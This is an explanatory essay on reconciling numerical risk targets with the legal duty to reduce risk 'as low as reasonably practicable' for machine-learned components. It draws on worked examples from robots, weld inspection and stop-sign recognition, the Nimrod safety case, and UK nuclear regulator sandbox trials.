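The manual figures assume that human inspectors never miss a defect. The group acknowledges this and says its method works equally well with realistic error rates. It does, but the figures would change. If inspectors missed about 1 in 80 welds that lacked penetration, manual inspection for that defect would cost as much as full automation.

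An operator should measure how well its existing inspections perform before comparing a network with them, because real inspections can be far from perfect. HSE's *Radiograph duplication and falsification* describes the construction of a large steam boiler with hundreds of tube welds, where an inspector noticed duplicate films. The investigation found that people had falsified weld images on a large scale and taken shortcuts to spend less time on the site. Because this was a case of fraud, it shouldn't be used to estimate how often honest inspectors make mistakes.

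The assumption also affects what the £5,107 means. Manual inspection is the cheapest strategy for welds that lack penetration, and in the example it catches every defect. More testing can therefore change the decision only by showing that the network is good enough to replace the inspectors. The £5,107 is the expected saving from that change, not the value of any reduction in risk. The calculation would be more relevant to ALARP if an operator already relied on the network, because further tests might then show that it missed too many defects and lead the operator to bring the inspectors back.

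An operator also cannot choose a different strategy for each type of weld, because it has to inspect a weld to find out its type. The group accepts that a new project would need an estimate of how common each defect is. The operator could then calculate the value of testing for the whole mixture of welds. It should also count every weld that the network will inspect, since a test too expensive for one site may well be worth its cost to a supplier whose network inspects welds at a hundred sites.

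Even with these corrections, the operator could not replace manual inspection on cost alone where it is the relevant good practice, because HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice provides. The operator would first have to show that the network, with whatever human checks remain, catches dangerous defects at least as reliably as the inspectors do.

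## How the two claims conflict or hide each other's faults

An assessor who receives both a target claim and a practicability claim for a component has to check each separately and then compare them. The claims often depend on the same data and estimates, so a single mistake can make both look sound.

### The four outcomes

Each claim can be true or false, which gives four outcomes.

| Practicability claim | Target claim | Decision |
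|---|---|---|
| True | True | Accept the component for the stated use |
| False | True | Carry out the missing measures; good test results do not excuse their absence |
| True | False | Do not use the component in this way; redesign the system, narrow the scope or give up the application |
| False | False | Do not use the component; carry out the missing measures and test again on new data |

If the component meets its target but lacks a reasonable measure, the duty-holder may need months to add it. ONRSR's *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), a guide from Australia's rail safety regulator, requires duty-holders to consider interim controls, such as restrictions on operation. The factory robot's owner could run it more slowly until the proximity sensors arrived.

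A claim can also be unproven rather than false. Suppose a stop-sign recogniser misses 10 signs in 10,000 test images. Its observed miss rate is half the limit of 1 in 500, but to show with 99.99% confidence that its true rate is within the limit, it could miss at most 5 signs in a test of that size. The developers may only need more test images. If it instead misses 300 in 100,000, its true miss rate is almost certainly above the limit, and more images will not help. Similarly, developers who kept no record of the measures they rejected may have done everything reasonable, but nobody can tell. British law puts the burden of proof on the duty-holder, so an unproven practicability claim fails.

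### Six ways the pair can fail

Once a component has passed its test, its developers may stop looking for improvements. This usually shows in the register of safety measures, where the entries end at about the date of the test or the developers reject later ideas on the grounds that the component already meets its target. Some developers may even remove a safeguard because the risk is well below the limit. ONRSR accepts this only in limited circumstances, such as when newer controls have made the old one largely redundant. It does not accept removing a control to save money if nobody has considered whether keeping it is reasonably practicable.

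Developers who miss the target may argue that they did their best. In the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recommends a list of traps by the York researcher Tim Kelly that includes the "apologetic safety case". The writer of such a case admits that something "doesn't quite work as intended" and then explains why this is acceptable, to avoid a redesign. With a numerical target, the sign of this is a limit, scope or definition of failure that changed after the first test results. A change of scope can be legitimate if the system can enforce the new scope and the developers test the component again within it.

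The practicability duty is part of the reason developers tune a model on its test data. They are supposed to fix the faults they know about, and testing is a good way to find faults. The usual sign of this tuning is a log that shows several test runs on the same data. The developers should still fix the faults, but then test the model on new images. They could prepare by collecting several test sets at the start and keeping all but one sealed.

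Developers may also improve the model after its final test and release the new version with the old test result. The new model is probably safer on average, but extra training on images of workers in gloves might make it worse in dim light. The old result would not reveal this because it comes from a model that nobody will use. An assessor can detect the change by comparing the version number in the test report with the one on the robot.

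A runtime monitor can support both claims, but its false alarms may cause accidents of their own. Suppose the robot's monitor flags 1 encounter in 100, the robot stops sharply each time, and 1 sharp stop in 100,000 injures someone with a falling load. At 10 encounters an hour, the number of injuries per hour is

10 × 1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000,000

This equals the robot's entire collision allowance, and none of these injuries counts as a misread gesture. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, in which engineers add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay and then have to consider the hazards if it fails. An assessor should look for injuries and near misses in encounters where the component's output was correct.

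Finally, a measure may move risk from one group to another. Suppose a company's robots hit its own workers twice a year. After the company reroutes them through a loading bay, they hit workers only once every two years but also hit visiting lorry drivers once a year. Total collisions fall from 2 a year to 1.5, which helps the target claim, and the company can list the new route as a safety measure. But the drivers were previously at no risk. Only separate figures for each group, before and after the change, would show that risk had moved to them.

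### One wrong number that clears both claims

The hardest fault to notice is an error in a number that both claims use. Suppose a company tests a component on a million encounters and finds 4 misreadings, or 1 in 250,000. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1 in 109,000, so the component meets a limit of 1 in 100,000. The company then considers a further safety measure that costs £400,000 and would save £100,000 of expected harm at the estimated failure rate. The cost is 4 times the benefit, so with a disproportion factor of 3 the company may reject the measure, and both claims appear to be true.

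Suppose the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, perhaps because the people labelling the test data overlooked most of the misreadings. Both claims are then wrong, because both relied on that estimate. The component misreads 1 encounter in 25,000, which is four times the limit. The measure would save £1 million, so the company should have adopted it.

| True failure rate compared with the estimate | Harm the measure would prevent | Ratio of cost to benefit | Is the measure required? | Does the component meet its limit? |
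|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | £100,000 | 4.0 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 times | £150,000 | 2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 times | £300,000 | 1.3 | Yes | No |
| 10 times | £1,000,000 | 0.4 | Yes | No |

In this example, the practicability claim becomes false once the true rate is a third higher than the estimate, whereas the component stays within its limit until the true rate is two and a half times the estimate. A developer whose estimate is well below the target may therefore still have rejected a measure that the law requires.

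Like an error in the failure rate, an error in the assumed effectiveness of another safeguard can affect both claims. The makers of the factory robot assumed that its proximity sensor would prevent 99% of collisions. That assumption relaxed the gesture component's limit to 1 misreading in 1,000. In the example of 500 robots, it also made extra training images look too expensive, at 6.4 times their benefit. If the sensor prevents only 90% of collisions, the limit should be 1 in 10,000, and the images cost only 0.64 times their benefit. By contrast, an error in the price of the images would affect only the practicability claim.

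Underestimating a risk can also lead the duty-holder to check less than the actual risk requires. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major chemical hazards, says that an ALARP demonstration should be proportionate to the level of risk. For a broadly acceptable risk, the duty-holder may rely on up-to-date codes, standards and good practice.

Assessors can guard against shared errors by recalculating both claims with less favourable values of each shared number. ONRSR recommends such sensitivity checks. It also says that where the figures are uncertain, duty-holders should assume they will adopt a measure unless there is a compelling case against it. Under that rule, the company could hardly reject its £400,000 measure, because an error of one third would reverse the decision.

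### Component claims that do not add up

Many systems contain several learned components, often from different suppliers, and each supplier may argue that the risk from its own part is ALARP. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP*, examined a wide range of real safety cases and found that their writers commonly claimed the risk from a whole system was ALARP because they had reduced the risk from each hazard to ALARP. They typically gave no justification for this step. Military buyers often ask for a separate ALARP claim for each subsystem, which encourages the same reasoning.

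The paper gives six reasons why the step can fail:

- The list of hazards may be incomplete.
- Two hazards may depend on each other, so that the writer counts the same source of risk twice.
- Systems may interact or fail from a common cause.
- A measure against one risk may increase another, as when a measure against fire on a submarine makes drowning more likely.
- A measure may be too expensive for any one hazard but worth its cost across several.
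- Several measures may depend on a limited resource, such as an operator's attention, which runs out if the hazards occur together.

Shared costs are a particular problem for learned components, because any change to a model requires a new test. Suppose a test costs £200,000, and the developers know of five possible improvements, each of which would cost £5,000 and prevent £30,000 of harm. Considered separately, each improvement costs £205,000 with its test, which is 6.8 times its benefit, so the developers could reject all five. If they make all five and test once, the total cost is £225,000, which is 1.5 times the total benefit of £150,000, so they should make the improvements.

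Operators' attention matters just as much. A supervisor may be able to deal with one doubtful gesture an hour. But the robot's navigation, load detection and gesture components may all refer doubtful cases to the same person. If poor lighting affects all three at once, the supervisor may not deal with any of the cases properly, even though each supplier could have a good argument for its own component.

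The remedy in the paper is to compare designs for the whole system. In slightly simplified form, a design with risk R and cost C is ALARP if no alternative with lower risk R′ and cost C′ satisfies

C′ − C ≤ F · (R − R′)

where F is the disproportion factor and R is the money value of the expected harm. The alternatives include designs that no component supplier would propose, such as one without the supplier's component.

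Target claims are easier to combine than practicability claims. The chance that at least one of several components fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures are related. An engineer can therefore divide the system's risk allowance among its parts and add up the results, provided that the list of dangerous failures is complete. Practicability claims can't be added in this way, so the organisation that assembles the system has to make its own practicability claim for the whole system.

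#### Who benefits from the reduction

Two designs may both be ALARP but distribute the risk differently. Menon and colleagues describe two ways of choosing between them. Under "fairness in improvement", every group gets some reduction in risk, even if one group remains in more danger than another. Under "fairness in outcome", the effort goes first to the group in most danger, and the others may gain nothing.

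They also show how separate teams can shift risk without knowing it. More realistic military training is more dangerous, but it prepares people better for dangerous operations. A team responsible only for training might make it safer by holding exercises only in daylight, and so increase the danger of operating at night. The training and operations teams can agree to accept more risk in training if they know about each other and someone calculates the total risk to personnel, but not if each has to prove its own ALARP claim in isolation.

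Australian rail law leaves less room for such trades. ONRSR says every risk must be as low as is reasonably practicable, and it does not let operators remove a control merely to spend the money where the risk is higher. It also expects a written agreement if relaxing one company's controls would increase another's risk. An Australian operator could still choose between designs for a new system, but it would struggle to justify withdrawing protection from one group to help another.

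### Reducing the risk or measuring it better

A duty-holder can spend money on reducing a risk or on estimating it more accurately. The nuclear industry calls the second kind of work "independent confidence building measures". Menon and colleagues point out that a better estimate may show that the risk is lower than people thought, without changing the risk itself. They found no consensus on whether an ALARP argument should use the worst-case risk or the expected one.

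In the £400,000 example, the choice of estimate would decide whether the company must adopt the safety measure. The company compared the upper bound on the failure rate with its limit but used the lower best estimate to value the measure. At the upper bound, the measure's benefit would be £229,000 and the ratio of cost to benefit would be 1.7, which is low enough that the company would have to adopt it.

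Suppose the company instead extends its test to 10 million encounters and finds 40 misreadings. The estimated rate is still 1 in 250,000, but the upper bound falls from 2.3 times the estimate to 1.3 times. Even at the upper bound, the measure now saves only £130,000, and the ratio rises to just over 3. The company may reject the measure, although the risk to workers has not changed.

This might be the right decision. The company has learned that the measure is probably poor value, and it might have learned the opposite. But if the extra testing cost £300,000, the company could have bought the measure for only a little more. Before paying for further tests, it should compare their cost with the cost of reducing the risk. A safety case can use the best estimate to calculate average harm and the upper bound to protect against a lucky test result, but its writer should say whether swapping the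 two would change the decision.

### When a second argument adds little confidence

Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two different arguments, called legs, as they did for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In a typical case, one leg relies on testing and the other on a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. If each leg alone justifies 90% confidence and the legs are independent, the two together justify 99%.

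The practicability and target claims are different claims and a safety case needs both, so they are not two legs in this sense. An assessor who is 90% confident in each may be only 80% confident that both are true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reached a similar conclusion about a safety case against misuse for cyberattacks that needed several separate claims to all hold.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help, but leaves the question open.

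However, evidence of good development can provide a second argument for the target claim. An assessor might reason that a recogniser very probably meets its limit because it passed its test and its developers also searched hard for faults. How much confidence the search adds depends on what the two arguments have in common.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, begin with the weakness of a single leg. If a system handles 4,603 demands without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This assumes that the test is representative and the demands are independent. If the engineers are only 99% sure of those assumptions, and the claim might be false whenever the assumptions are, their doubt about the claim is up to

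0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02

which is twice as much as before. More tests of the same kind could never bring this figure below 0.01. A second leg is useful because it may not need the same assumptions.

A second leg of the argument adds much less confidence if it relies on the same assumptions as the first. Suppose each leg leaves 10% doubt, and half of that comes from a shared assumption, such as the accuracy of the labelling instructions. Even if the legs are otherwise independent, the combined doubt is about 5.3%, rather than the 1% that full independence would give. The test and the search for faults are likely to share labels, cameras and ideas about which situations are difficult.

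Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an argument with a testing leg and a proof leg, where mistakes in the specification could affect both. In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third. But they found that a second leg could reduce confidence even when all its evidence was favourable.

For example, suppose 1,000 recognisers have passed their tests. The labelling instructions were sound for 900 of them. For the other 100, the instructions told people to ignore half-hidden signs, so the tests missed an important danger. The developers then search each recogniser for remaining faults, using data labelled in the same way.

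| Labelling instructions | Does the recogniser meet its limit? | Passed the test | Also had no faults found in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | 880 | 264 |
| Sound | No | 20 | 2 |
| Flawed | Yes | 50 | 48 |
| Flawed | No | 50 | 45 |

Of the 1,000 recognisers, 930 meet their limit, so before the search an assessor should be 93% confident that any one of them does. The search finds no faults in 359 of them, and only 312 of those, or 87%, meet their limit. The share is lower even though, under either set of instructions, a search is more likely to find nothing if the recogniser meets its limit. Finding no faults is unusual with sound instructions and normal with flawed ones, so a clean result makes it more likely that the instructions were flawed.

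Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems. For learned components, the lesson is to make the second argument as different as possible from the first. A search by another team, with its own labels and images, would be more useful than a longer search by the original developers.

### Whether targets contradict the legal duty

Some Australian engineers think numerical targets do not belong in safety arguments. Robinson (2006), in *Common Law Safety Cases*, argues that a safety case should mainly show that all sensible, practicable precautions are in place, so target risk levels are "not strictly relevant". On this view, a business must stop any activity that is prohibitively dangerous. For other activities, it should estimate risk only to judge whether a precaution is worth the effort.

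Robinson developed the argument with Gaye Francis in a 2019 book. Cranenburgh, summarising it for Engineers Australia, contrasts two methods. Under ALARP, an organisation reduces a risk until it falls below a target it has chosen subjectively. Under SFAIRP, it checks whether each practicable precaution is reasonable, even after the risk becomes "tolerable". Robinson, Perera and Francis apply the same thinking to dams, whose failures are rare but catastrophic. They want dam owners to be able to prove their diligence to a court after a disaster. In the podcast episode *SFAIRP vs ALARP*, Francis and Robinson add that courts expect people always to be diligent, but not always to be right.

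The regulators HSE, ONR and ONRSR do not accept this contrast and treat the two terms as equivalent. ONRSR also encourages railway companies to set numerical criteria and considers an upper limit on risk good practice. But it warns that such criteria must not weaken the legal duty, and that a company cannot ignore a risk merely because it is small.

The regulators are right about the law. What Robinson and Francis call ALARP is the mistake of stopping risk reduction once the target is met. Their criticism is still useful, because a numerical target makes that mistake easy to make.

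Their alternative also contains a limit, because somebody has to decide when an activity is prohibitively dangerous. Engineers may recognise such a danger in a dam or mine from experience, but they may need a calculation to see it in a new learned component, such as the recogniser that misses 1 stop sign in 200. The alternative is also vulnerable to wrong estimates, because judging what a precaution is worth requires a failure rate.

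Their approach is strongest where the limit is so low that nobody could test whether a system meets it, as with a dam or a component that must fail less than once in a million uses. In those cases, a list of sound precautions is better evidence than a number that isn't credible. Where developers can test against the limit, ONRSR's position is the most sensible. It sets an upper limit that rules some systems out, but no lower figure at which developers can stop looking for improvements.

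### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped into a bay that contained a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined why it had not prevented the accident.

The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes errors by three organisations. BAE Systems, which did the first two phases of the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fatal fire hazard, H73. The Ministry of Defence's project team then rated H73 "Tolerable", although the review found that it plainly was not. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without having read any of its reports.

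Army Technology reports that the project team's leader, Baber, said the team had graded such an explosion "improbable", and that a higher grade would have warranted further action. The grade therefore both helped make the risk look acceptable and removed the reason to reduce it, as the wrong failure rate did in the £400,000 example. Haddon-Cave, who led the review, says the safety case never addressed the lack of a fire-suppression system in that bay.

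Calling the risk "tolerable" should not have ended work on it. Ministry of Defence (2013) guidance, published after the accident, quotes a definition under which people must keep a tolerable risk under review and reduce it further if they can. But many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and did not respond adequately when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

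The case is only a partial parallel. The team used a verbal grade instead of a tested failure probability. The review also blamed incompetence, complacency, budget cuts and years of reorganisation, and people working in those conditions might have filled in a better-structured safety case just as carelessly. Still, a separate practicability claim would have required someone to list fire suppression as an option and justify leaving it out, however unlikely the team thought a fire was.

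### A reviewer's checklist

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to direct attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also criticised audits that checked whether people had followed a process but not whether the argument was sound. The checklist therefore requires records and calculations that a reviewer can inspect.

| What to ask for | What should worry the reviewer |
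|---|---|
| A list of the numbers that both claims use, with their sources | Nobody has recalculated both claims with values three and ten times worse |
| The failure rate used in each calculation | The cost-benefit analysis uses a lower rate than the target claim, without explanation |
| Dated records of the limit, the scope and the definition of failure | Any of them changed after the first test results |
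| The register of rejected measures | Entries stop when the component passes its test, or "target met" is the reason for rejection |
| A log of every use of the test data | The developers tested several versions on the same data |
| The version numbers of the tested and released models | They differ |
| The number of warnings and what happened after each | Nobody has counted the harm that false alarms cause |
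| The risk to each group before and after each measure | Only the total is available |
| A comparison of designs for the whole system | Each supplier considered only its own component |
| The assumptions behind each argument | Arguments presented as independent use the same labels, simulator or experts |
| The evidence behind every low risk rating | The main evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet |
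| The objections that operators and outside experts raised | There are none, or the reviewers checked only the paperwork |

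## Keeping both claims true after release

A safety case describes a component at the time of its release, and both claims can become false later even if nobody changes the component. The target claim weakens as the conditions of use diverge from those in the test data. The practicability claim weakens as better or cheaper safety measures appear, because the duty to reduce risk lasts as long as the system operates. New test results can support the target claim again, but they won't show whether a safety measure the company once rejected is now practicable, for example because a sensor has fallen to a tenth of its earlier price.

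### Setting a date for the next test

Kläs and colleagues assume that the share of uses outside the target application scope grows over time. Developers can use a forecast of that growth to decide when to test again.

Suppose the stop-sign recogniser passed its test with an upper bound of 0.0015 on its miss rate, against a target of 0.002. The developers count every use outside the scope as a failure, so the target claim holds only while such uses make up at most about 0.0005 of all uses. Suppose this share is 0.0002 at release and grows by 0.0001 a quarter.

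| Quarters after release | Share of uses outside the scope | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0019 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.0021 |

The margin is gone after nine months. If the developers need three months to collect and label new images, they must start by the sixth month. The new images must include the new conditions, such as a redesigned sign. Repeating the old test would produce the same 0.0015 and would not change the share outside the scope.

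If the release test had found about 80 misses in 100,000 images instead of 106, the bound would be 0.0012, and the margin would last six quarters instead of three.

The nine-month date depends on the forecast being accurate. If the share grew by 0.0002 a quarter, the margin would last four and a half months, and a sudden change of sign design could use it up in a week. The developers should treat nine months as the latest date and bring it forward if fleet records show faster growth than forecast.

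Conditions can also change within the scope. The factory robot in the earlier example met its limit because only 5% of encounters were in dim light, where it misread gestures ten times as often as in bright light. A new night shift could easily raise that share above about 11%, and the robot would then exceed its limit.

### When a rejected measure becomes practicable

ONR expects duty-holders to review good practice regularly and to compare the safety of old facilities with modern good practice, even where the standards did not exist when the facilities were built. If a full upgrade is not reasonably practicable, they should still look for partial upgrades.

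For learned components, the comparison with good practice may change within months. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, warns that any definition of good practice for developing AI may become outdated very quickly.

The company with 500 robots could argue against buying extra training images because they cost £60,000 and would prevent only £9,300 of harm over ten years. With a disproportion factor of 3, that argument fails if the price drops below about £28,000. It also fails if the price stays at £60,000 but the fleet grows to about 1,100 robots, since the same images would improve all of them. The company could record both thresholds beside the rejected measure, so later reviewers know what would reverse the decision.

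But the case for buying the images weakens as the robots age. When the robots have five years left instead of ten, the images would prevent half as much harm, and the company could refuse them at any price above about £14,000. ONR accepts arguments based on a short remaining life only if the end date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away, so a company that keeps postponing its robots' retirement could not use this argument.

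Makers who sell the same design for years must also decide whether to reopen their ALARP arguments for each new copy. For nuclear reactors, ONR may let an existing plant serve as the template for the next without reopening the old arguments, if the risks are low and the timescales reasonable. The builder must still take account of what it has learned from construction and operation. A robot maker could reasonably follow the same rule over a few months of production, but the case for doing so would be much weaker with a model trained three years earlier.

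### What a retrained model inherits

Developers who find that conditions have changed will often retrain the model. Adelard points out that retraining affects the model's behaviour on every input, including those it used to handle correctly, so the developers must repeat all the tests. They may be able to do that fairly quickly with fresh test images. Field evidence is the hardest to replace, because it comes from the years the old version spent in use, which the developers cannot repeat.

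On a strict view, the new version inherits none of the evidence from the old version's use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They find this too harsh because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically.

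They propose giving the new version partial credit for the old version's record. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and a conservative Bayesian calculation determines how much the old record should count. In their example of a self-driving car, the target is at most one death per 100 million miles, and the assessor is 90% confident in advance that each version is a hundred times safer than that. The table, calculated with their formula, shows how far the new version must drive without a death before the assessor can be 95% confident that it meets the target, assuming the assessor is 95% confident that it is no worse than the old one.

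| Miles the old version drove without a death | Miles the new version must drive |
|---|---|
| No credit for the old version | 76 million |
| 76 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The last row follows from the assumptions, although it looks wrong. The assessor has allowed a 5% chance that the new version is worse and has not ruled out that this happens when the old version was almost perfect. An extremely long clean record makes that combination relatively more likely. The assessor would need evidence against this possibility before using such a record.

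The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that the 95% confidence in the new version is justified. Salako and colleagues suggest basing this figure on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse, since fixing one fault sometimes introduces another. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 20 retrainings make the system worse, a team would need 59 earlier retrainings, none of which did. It could judge them only by error rates in tests, because deaths are too rare to use for comparing versions.

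Partial credit is easier to justify if the developers leave the model unchanged and add an independent safety monitor. The new system should then fail only where the old one also failed. Salako and colleagues would be very confident, but not certain, that such a change doesn't make the system less reliable, because an added safety device can occasionally do so.

### Putting systems into use gradually

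Even an unchanged system deserves less confidence at release than its calculated failure probability would justify. Strigini (2025) imagines an assessor who is 90% sure that the chance of an accident is 1 in 10 million per mission, but thinks it might otherwise be 1 in 100. The overall chance of an accident is then about 1 in 1,000 per mission, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Safe operation under close monitoring gradually reduces that doubt.

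Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a fleet can grow on this basis. Suppose an assessor is 92% confident that a vehicle's self-driving function has no dangerous faults. After any period without an accident, the assessor can be 95% confident that there will be none during about five times as much further operation. They call this further period the confidence horizon.

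Five vehicles that run for two years accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation. These last ten years if the fleet stays the same size, but only about ten months if ten new vehicles join every month. The operator can keep the horizon above 15 months by adding only three vehicles a month for the first year.

This version of the method suits the factory robot's conventional proximity sensor better than its gesture component, because few people would believe that a complex learned component has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues also describe an approximation for short pilots, in which the assessor needs confidence only that any faults are very unlikely to cause an accident during the pilot. An assessor who is 80% confident of this and wants to be 90% confident that no accident will happen may plan for three times the past operation. One test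 car in the first month would justify three in the second and nine in the third.

The method works only if neither the system nor its use changes, so a summer pilot is weak evidence about winter. A single accident removes all the confidence gained from the pilot. Retraining restarts the count unless the developers can show that the new version is no worse, so a company that retrains every quarter without showing this would always have a short record.

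### Field indicators

Two RAND Corporation reports popularised a distinction between lagging indicators, such as accidents, and leading indicators, such as near misses or moments when a human driver has to take over. According to Bishop and colleagues, Koopman and Wagner argued in 2020 for using both to estimate a vehicle's safety and find improvements. The American standard UL 4600 includes this approach and an expectation that developers update the safety case with feedback from operation.

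An indicator is most useful if it tests a particular assumption in the safety case, because a bad reading then shows which part of the argument has failed.

| Assumption | What to check | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses outside the recogniser's scope grow by 0.0001 a quarter | Car locations and announcements of new sign designs | The share rises above the forecast |
| 1 robot encounter in 20 is in dim light | Light level at each encounter | The share approaches 1 in 9 |
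| The proximity sensor prevents 99% of collisions | Regular staged misreadings | The sensor fails more often than in the original trials |
| Extra training images are too expensive | Suppliers' prices and the size of the fleet | The price falls below £28,000 or the fleet reaches 1,100 |

Leading indicators matter because rare failures take a long time to appear. Suppose the 500 robots have the proximity sensor, and their gesture component misreads 1 in 1,000 encounters, exactly its relaxed limit. Over a year, in 2 million hours of operation, these misreadings would cause about 200 collisions without the sensor. The sensor prevents 198 of them, so 2 happen.

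If the component failed twice as often, collisions would rise from 2 a year to 4. The company would need about five years of records to reliably distinguish the increase from bad luck. The sensor's emergency stops would rise from about 17 a month to 33, an increase that would usually be clear within a month.

The same indicator can mislead if the sensor deteriorates. If the sensor prevented only 90% of collisions, emergency stops would fall from 198 a year to 180, which would look like an improvement, but collisions would rise from 2 to 20. The company therefore needs to repeat the staged tests of the sensor as well as count its stops.

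An early accident is also hard to interpret. Bishop and colleagues consider a system that exactly meets its target. After a tenth of the operation in which one accident is expected, it has about a 10% chance of having had one. A system ten times worse would have a 37% chance of having none in the same period. Neither an early accident nor the absence of one settles whether the target claim is true, though an accident should make the assessor much more doubtful.

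### Trials with Britain's nuclear regulator

ONR has used a regulatory sandbox to explore these problems with the companies it regulates. In a sandbox, regulators and companies work through examples before anyone applies for approval. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project, ending in March, in which participants built mock safety cases around three claims: that the requirements are adequate, that the system meets them initially, and that it will meet them in the future.

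Four nuclear companies supplied the examples. All the systems use models that stop learning before release.

| Task | Performance target | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in X-ray images of welds | Detect 90% of the defects that need action, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the films with such defects and samples the rest |
| Judging from video how runny radioactive sludge is | Judge at least two of every three drops correctly | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the waste container |
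| Picking out items of nuclear waste | Match the manual process, which makes no sorting errors; the model now detects about 80% of items | A gamma detector checks the items it picks out |

These targets are far less strict than the stop-sign limit because other protections are supposed to catch many of the mistakes. The weld target is the current industry standard, and a model could meet it by finding every defect in a test of 29 defective welds.

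Checking later that the weld model still meets its target would be harder. Suppose 1 weld in 100 has a defect that needs action and the model misses a tenth of them. About 1 cleared film in 1,000 then shows a defect that the model missed. A radiographer who rechecks 1 cleared film in 20 would find one such defect for every 20,000 films the model clears, so the miss rate could double without anyone noticing for a long time.

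The human check may also weaken, because radiographers who no longer examine every film get less practice at finding defects. ONR says safety cases must consider how growing reliance on AI affects staff skills in the long term, so an operator should periodically test its radiographers as well as its model.

#### Updates

ONR warns that planned upgrades and unplanned shifts in the data can both invalidate earlier evidence. It says not every change needs complete revalidation, and recommends assessing whether a change affects the inputs, the data quality, the model's behaviour or later safety functions. This is compatible with Adelard's advice to repeat all the tests after changing a model. For example, a retrained weld model would need the full test, while a new film scanner might need only a check that its images still resemble the test images. Companies that buy models from suppliers need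 contracts that give them traceable updates, because they remain legally responsible for safety.

Adelard sees more difficulty with models that keep learning during operation. Such models can adapt to new conditions, but their developers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases.

#### Phased deployment

ONR suggests that operators use trials and early operation to measure a system's errors, if the system can fail safely. They should begin with strict controls and may relax some as they gain experience, if they can show that those controls are unnecessarily burdensome. The Australian rail regulator's objection to removing controls just to save money still applies. An operator who wants to drop a second check on sorted waste should use error rates from the trial to show that keeping it would be grossly disproportionate to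 the remaining risk.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes an order of deployment for the whole industry. Operators would start with systems that pose minimal safety risk, such as those that predict maintenance needs. They would then deploy safety-related systems that conventional monitors can keep within limits, followed by systems that are harder to monitor but whose failures have tolerable consequences. Safety-critical uses would come last, under tight restrictions.

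Adelard expects the first low-integrity systems within one to five years and more complex ones within three to ten. It thinks the industry is still at the start of the first research phase, and it lists managing the risk from changes to AI systems over time as an unsolved problem. For now, the cautious choice is a fixed model with conventional protection around it and infrequent updates, because all three make field evidence easier to keep.

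In the sandbox, ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. This provides limited support for any particular system, because ONR did not assess a finished design and its findings are not a formal regulatory position. ONR plans to review how the applications have developed a year after the project.

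## Applying the pair to general-purpose AI models

Every system discussed so far, including those in ONR's sandbox, has a defined job in known surroundings. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer medical questions or control a robot, and its developer does not know in advance what people will ask it to do. The harms that worry developers most, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes human control, have never happened.

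Both facts undermine the formula p = Σ P(x) · w(x). P(x) is unknown because nobody can draw a representative sample of all future requests, and a criminal will choose the requests most likely to work. Whether a given output is dangerous, w(x), is also hard to judge, because the harm depends on what somebody does with it later. Past experience helps little because ChatGPT appeared only four years ago. By the rule used for test volumes, four years without an AI-caused catastrophe show with 95% confidence only that such catastrophes happen less often than about three times every four years. Even this assumes that today's models are no more dangerous than those of 2022.

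### Separating the model from its uses

The York researchers who developed AMLAS deal with the missing scope by dividing the argument. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a "balanced, integrated and grounded" structure. Its four parts cover the ethics of using AI for the task, the safety of the whole system in its setting, single-purpose models, and general-purpose models.

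If the factory robot's makers built its gesture component from a general-purpose model, they could still use the third part and test the component against the same limit of 1 misreading in 1,000 encounters. Both claims therefore still largely hold wherever the model has a defined job. One new difficulty is that the model may belong to another company. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers may update such models without notice, so the version the robot's makers tested may no longer exist.

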